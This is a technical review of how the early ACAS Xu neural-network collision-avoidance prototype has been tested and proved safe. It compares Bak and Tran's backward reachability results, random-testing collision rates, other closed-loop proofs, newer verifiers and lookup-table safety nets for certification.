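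The follow-up by Sheikhi and Bak shows that the collision rate depends strongly on which variables are sampled. They ran one million random encounters for each of eight benchmarks. When they varied the position, the heading and both speeds, 0.0008% of the same-altitude encounters ended in a collision, or eight in a million, close to the 11 in a million that Bak and Tran's average implies. (A caption describes the figures as collisions per million, but 0.0008 cannot be a count, so the percentage in the table's header must be right.) When they fixed the ownship's speed at 109 ft/s and the intruder's at 695 ft/s and varied only the intruder's heading, the rate rose to 0.2258%, or more than 2,000 in a million. That intruder is much slower than any in Bak and Tran's random collisions. Such collisions are easy to find by chance once the speeds and position are right, but uniform sampling over every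 variable rarely produces the right combination.

Sheikhi and Bak conclude that all their benchmarks are hard to falsify by random testing. This fits the benchmarks that vary most of the variables and the encounters with τ counting down, where six of the eight benchmarks produced no collisions. It does not fit the easier same-altitude benchmarks, one of which produced nearly 6,000 collisions in a million runs.

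The simulations also included intruders that turn at a constant rate. When every variable was sampled, 0.04 to 0.06% of these encounters ended in a collision, at least 50 times the rate for intruders that fly straight. The backward search's assumption that the intruder flies straight therefore favours the system.

### Which system the collisions concern

The networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe. The preprint's title refers to ACAS Xu without this qualification. Bak and Tran added the words "Early Prototype" to the title when they published the paper at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2022, and kept them for a poster at a machine learning workshop.

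By then, EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation electronics, had already published a standard for ACAS Xu. *ED-275 Vol. I "Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu"* (2020) contains the performance requirements, and *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms that track other aircraft and choose the advisories. Bak and Tran did not test these algorithms or any product built to the standard.

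The speeds are another reason for caution. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. The intruder exceeds this limit in three of the four printed traces, all except the slow-intruder collision. All four traces are within the networks' operating range, so they are fair tests of the networks. Random sampling also found collisions with intruders flying slower than 1,013 ft/s.

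Julian and colleagues describe how even the prototype included a filter as well as the networks. The filter turns noisy measurements into several weighted estimates of the aircraft's state. The system calculates a weighted sum of each advisory's scores across these estimates and picks the advisory with the best total. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, so the estimates should coincide and omitting the filter makes little difference to their analysis. In real flight, an intruder directly behind could produce estimates on both sides of the 180-degree boundary, and combining their scores might change when the advisory switches.

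The prototype also adjusted the scores before choosing. One penalty made COC less likely to be chosen after an alert if the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. An "online cost" (an adjustment made in flight) lowered the scores of COC and weak turns after a strong turn, so that strong alerts would not end too soon. Bak and Tran ran the networks without these additions.

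The two adjustments would probably not have prevented the four collisions. Once the system has advised a turn, it never returns to COC in any of the traces, so a lower score for COC would change nothing. The system changes a strong turn to a weak one only in the tail chase and the slow-ownship crossing. Holding the strong turn in the tail chase would have moved the ownship only about 12 ft by the end. In the crossing, holding a strong right turn from second 39 would have brought the aircraft even closer, to about 180 ft. However, Julian and colleagues explain only one online cost in detail, and others may have mattered.

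Bak and Tran did not test the original table either. Their result shows that the compressed controller is unsafe, but not that compression made it unsafe. The table, which also allows some risk of collision, might give the same advisories in those four encounters. Simulating the encounters with the table would settle the question, but Jia and Rinard could not get its data.

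## What has been proved safe, and under which limits

The search that found these collisions can also prove the quantized system safe. Bak and Tran could not prove safety for the full operating range, so they looked for a smaller range in which the system was safe. Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, which suggested that a fast enough ownship would always avoid a collision.

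The geometry makes this plausible. A 20-second weak turn changes the heading by 30 degrees at any speed. It moves an ownship flying at 1,100 ft/s about 5,600 ft to the side, but it moves one flying at 114 ft/s, as in the tail chase, less than 600 ft.

The proof succeeded for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The grid had steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which gave 3.7 million partitions. A server with 128 virtual processors checked them in about 32 minutes, and the slowest partition took 63 seconds.

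The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and refining the grid led to the fast-ownship collision at 964 ft/s. It failed only for encounters in which τ counts down. The quantized system was safe in this speed range too when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. However, the search also found a same-altitude collision at 881.6 ft/s, so safety in same-altitude flight remains undecided between 881.6 and 950 ft/s.

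The proved range has little practical use because the ACAS Xu standards limit ground speed to about 1,013 ft/s, and only the lowest 13 ft/s of the range falls within that limit.

### Rounding and the time between checks

Bak and Tran report no collisions when the original networks are used at these ownship speeds, but the proof covers only the quantized system, so it would apply to an aircraft only if its software rounded the network's inputs. The software would rotate the coordinates of each encounter so that the intruder flies due east, round the relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to the grid, and then run the network. The rotation is needed because the same grid laid in another direction would group different states together.

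The proof is also limited because the model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close at 2,400 ft/s. They cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in about 0.42 seconds, so they can enter and leave it between checks. This can happen at any closing speed above 1,000 ft/s, and almost every head-on encounter is faster than that when the ownship is in the proved range.

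Checking only at intervals matters less for a proof than for a simulation, because a proof covers every starting position. Suppose two aircraft fly straight and pass through the danger zone between checks. Another permitted encounter begins a fraction of a second earlier on the same paths, and one of its checks falls inside the zone, so the search would find that encounter. The argument is weaker when aircraft turn, because the shifted encounter reaches each decision at a slightly different place, may receive different advisories, and no longer follows exactly the same path.

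Bak and Tran reply that conservative time discretization, a standard technique for hybrid systems, could close the gap, but they did not carry out this extension. It would enlarge the set of collision states to include every state from which the aircraft would enter the danger zone before the next check. The once-a-second search would then start from this larger set. For straight flight at a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, the enlarged zone has about four times the area of the original circle, so the extra computation looks manageable, although enlarging the set could produce false alarms.

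When τ decreases, the model counts a collision only at the moment τ reaches 0. Real aircraft whose vertical separation changes by 20 ft/s stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for ten seconds, but the proof covers only the first instant of that period.

The replayed collisions remain valid despite these limits, because they happened without rounding and with a separation below 500 ft at a whole second. More frequent checks could only reveal more collisions.

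### Other closed-loop proofs

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed HCAS in 2019 by working forward from the starting states. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also worked forward, but on the public ACAS Xu networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) studies networks that advise climbs and descents.

| Analysis | Networks | Speeds | States covered | Rounding |
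|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran, fast ownship | ACAS Xu, all 45 | ownship 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder 0 to 1,200 ft/s | all positions and headings | yes |
| Bak and Tran, fixed speeds | ACAS Xu, all 45 | 200 and 185 ft/s | all positions and headings | yes |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HCAS | 200 and 185 ft/s | distances under 50,000 ft | no |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 5 of 45 | one pair per scenario | ten small sets | no |
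| Teuber and colleagues | vertical avoidance, 8 networks | ownship climbing or descending at up to 100 ft/s | intruders in level flight | no |

Julian and Kochenderfer's method divides the state space into cells and works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. Bak and Tran report that this took 227 CPU hours for HCAS, mostly spent analysing the networks over 74 million cells. HCAS is easier to analyse than ACAS Xu because it has fewer networks and half as many units per layer. When Bak and Tran fixed the same two speeds for ACAS Xu, only 38,400 partitions remained, and their search proved all of them safe in 60.6 seconds.

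The 60.6 seconds is elapsed time, while the other figure is CPU time. If all 128 processors were busy, the backward search used a little over two CPU hours. That is about 1/100 of the forward method's CPU time, not 1/13,000 as a direct comparison of the figures would imply. The backward search also proved less about flying conditions, whereas the forward method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, and needs no rounding step in the aircraft. However, the forward method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so an apparent collision may not correspond to any real encounter.

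Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose ten encounters, nine with both aircraft flying in roughly the same direction and one head-on. They used two tools to show that all ten were safe. One tool allowed the ownship's starting position to vary by up to 100 ft, and the other by 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. Even the larger region of starting positions covers only about 0.03% of the area within the system's range, and each encounter has a single heading and a single pair of speeds. The controller also ran every two seconds instead of every second.

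One of the ten is a tail chase with the intruder at 900 ft/s and the ownship at 462.6 ft/s. Its safety does not conflict with the tail-chase collision, which occurred at speeds of 1,100 and 114 ft/s.

### Proofs without a time limit

A forward analysis usually follows an encounter for a fixed number of steps. Bak and Tran's proofs cover encounters of any length, because the search continues backward until no earlier states remain. Teuber and colleagues also cover encounters of any length, but they use a very different method.

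They start from a control envelope, a set of rules that states which actions are allowed in each situation. Differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with continuous motion, makes it possible to prove such an envelope safe without mentioning a neural network. The proof supplies an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as it takes only allowed actions. If I(s) means that state s lies in the invariant, and C(s, a) that action a is allowed there, it remains to show for the network N that

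I(s) → C(s, N(s)) for every state s.

This open-loop property implies closed-loop safety by induction. The system starts inside the invariant and each allowed action keeps it there, so it never reaches a collision. Properties such as φ3 lack this link to the aircraft's motion.

Such conditions contain nonlinear formulas, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate the formulas with linear pieces, then check any apparent violation exactly. A naive expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion queries for the collision-avoidance networks, but their procedure needed about 19,000.

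They used an existing envelope for vertical manoeuvres and analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than COC. Against intruders in level flight, the networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe. The tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states for each of them, taking around four to five hours per network. In one example, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb and the aircraft have an NMAC six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, all eight networks had counterexamples, including the two that were safe against level flight.

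A violation found by this method is weaker evidence that the networks are unsafe than one of Bak and Tran's witnesses. The method checks every state in the invariant, including states that a normal encounter might never reach, whereas a witness starts outside the system's range and follows the networks' advisories until the collision. The proofs also do not cover COC advisories.

Like Rober and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues object to quantization, which the latter describe as "effectively analyzing only a surrogate system". The objection applies to the safety proofs but not to the replayed collisions. The approach used by Teuber and colleagues has not replaced backreachability for ACAS Xu, because it would need a proven envelope for turns and the one they used covers only vertical manoeuvres.

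### The 2023 benchmark and newer verifiers

Sheikhi and Bak proposed their eight closed-loop benchmarks partly to give verifiers intermediate goals. The easiest vary a single quantity, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest varies position, heading and both speeds. They believed tools could not yet handle the hardest one. Optional variants add position errors of 100 ft, turn rates that differ from the advisory by up to 0.2 degrees a second, delays of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16 with 16 state variables.

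Most of these benchmarks cannot be proved safe, because Sheikhi and Bak's own simulations produced collisions in all eight with the aircraft at the same altitude and in two with τ counting down. Bak and Tran had already found collisions over the range of the hardest benchmark, so only five properties could still be true. The others can still be used to test how well a tool finds collisions or separates safe regions from unsafe ones.

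The proposal appeared at a workshop that also hosts an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers, but the competition had not adopted it by 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 benchmarks, the same as the year before. The only one about collision avoidance is a vertical system with starting altitudes that span 4 ft, four possible climb rates and an encounter that lasts ten steps. One tool, CORA, settled each case in under 0.2 seconds and found some unsafe.

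Two general-purpose verifiers from 2026 are still far from handling an ACAS Xu encounter. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues describe one of them in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). It computes sets of states forward from the start and backward from the unsafe states, and proves safety if the two do not meet. It encloses the network and the motion in linear constraints, which an optimisation solver handles, and needs no rounding. The backward part was tested over five steps, on a moving cart, a simple car and a rotating rigid body. Bak and Tran's collisions took from about 60 to more than 150 steps, at one step per second.

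*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which works forward and splits a problem into smaller ones wherever its bounds are too loose. It handled 10 of 12 test cases from the 2025 competition, with up to 12 state variables and 50 time steps. It proved six of the eight true properties and computed the reachable states for the four false ones. CLIPPER assumes that the network's output enters the equations of motion directly. ACAS Xu instead picks the best of five scores and then switches to another network, so CLIPPER would need an extension to handle it.

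Neither tool was tested on ACAS Xu, and none of the proofs described here covers its full range. No sound verifier can prove the public networks safe over that range, because the collisions are real. Such a proof would require retrained networks or a modified controller.

### What a regulator could accept

Bak and Tran suggest that a rounding layer could make certification easier. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table, whatever the size or type of its network. The aircraft never stores this table, because the network computes each entry when needed. On the 500 ft grid, the table would have about 1.5 billion entries for each of the 45 networks, compared with 120 million grid points in the whole original table.

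The researchers expect rounding to reduce performance only slightly, but they did not measure its effect on collision or alert rates. A 500 ft cell is as wide as the radius of the danger zone, so performance could drop most at close range.

The number of inputs is a harder limit. If a controller had two more variables, with 20 grid steps each, the 1.27 million partitions of the first search would become about 500 million. Checking them at the pace of the fast-ownship proof would take three days, and another two such variables would raise this to more than three years. These estimates assume that each partition takes no longer to check, even though sets with more dimensions touch more cells. Bak's *CAREER* project, which began in 2023, therefore aims at controllers with few inputs. It also explores ways to represent non-convex sets, which could reduce the repeated splitting that slows the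 search.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes a different use of rounding. A safety net stores the original table's advisory for every grid point where the network disagrees with the table. In flight, it rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combination therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a worse network makes the list of exceptions longer.

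For HCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of grid points, and the complete safety net took 4.76 MiB. This construction suits the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks developers to bound a network's errors for inputs outside its training data. Statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net avoids this problem because developers check every input the network can receive. For an earlier design, Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over continuous regions as well, but only for τ = 0 and one pair of speeds.

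Agreement with the table does not guarantee safety, because even a perfect safety net will steer two aircraft into an NMAC if the table does. The HCAS version also fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, so each of its 40 parts has only 53,792 grid points. The full ACAS Xu range would need about 1.2 billion per part. If the networks still erred at 0.35% of those points, the 40 parts would have about 170 million exceptions. Even at five bytes each, these exceptions would take around 840 MB, more than the 512 MB of memory in the flight computer that the paper uses for comparison.

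A safety net receives only finitely many inputs, so a backward search could in principle check the exact controller that flies and test whether the table itself allows collisions. However, safety nets round distance and angles, while Bak and Tran's method relies on square cells in x and y. Either the search would have to handle curved cells, or the designers would have to build the table on a square grid.
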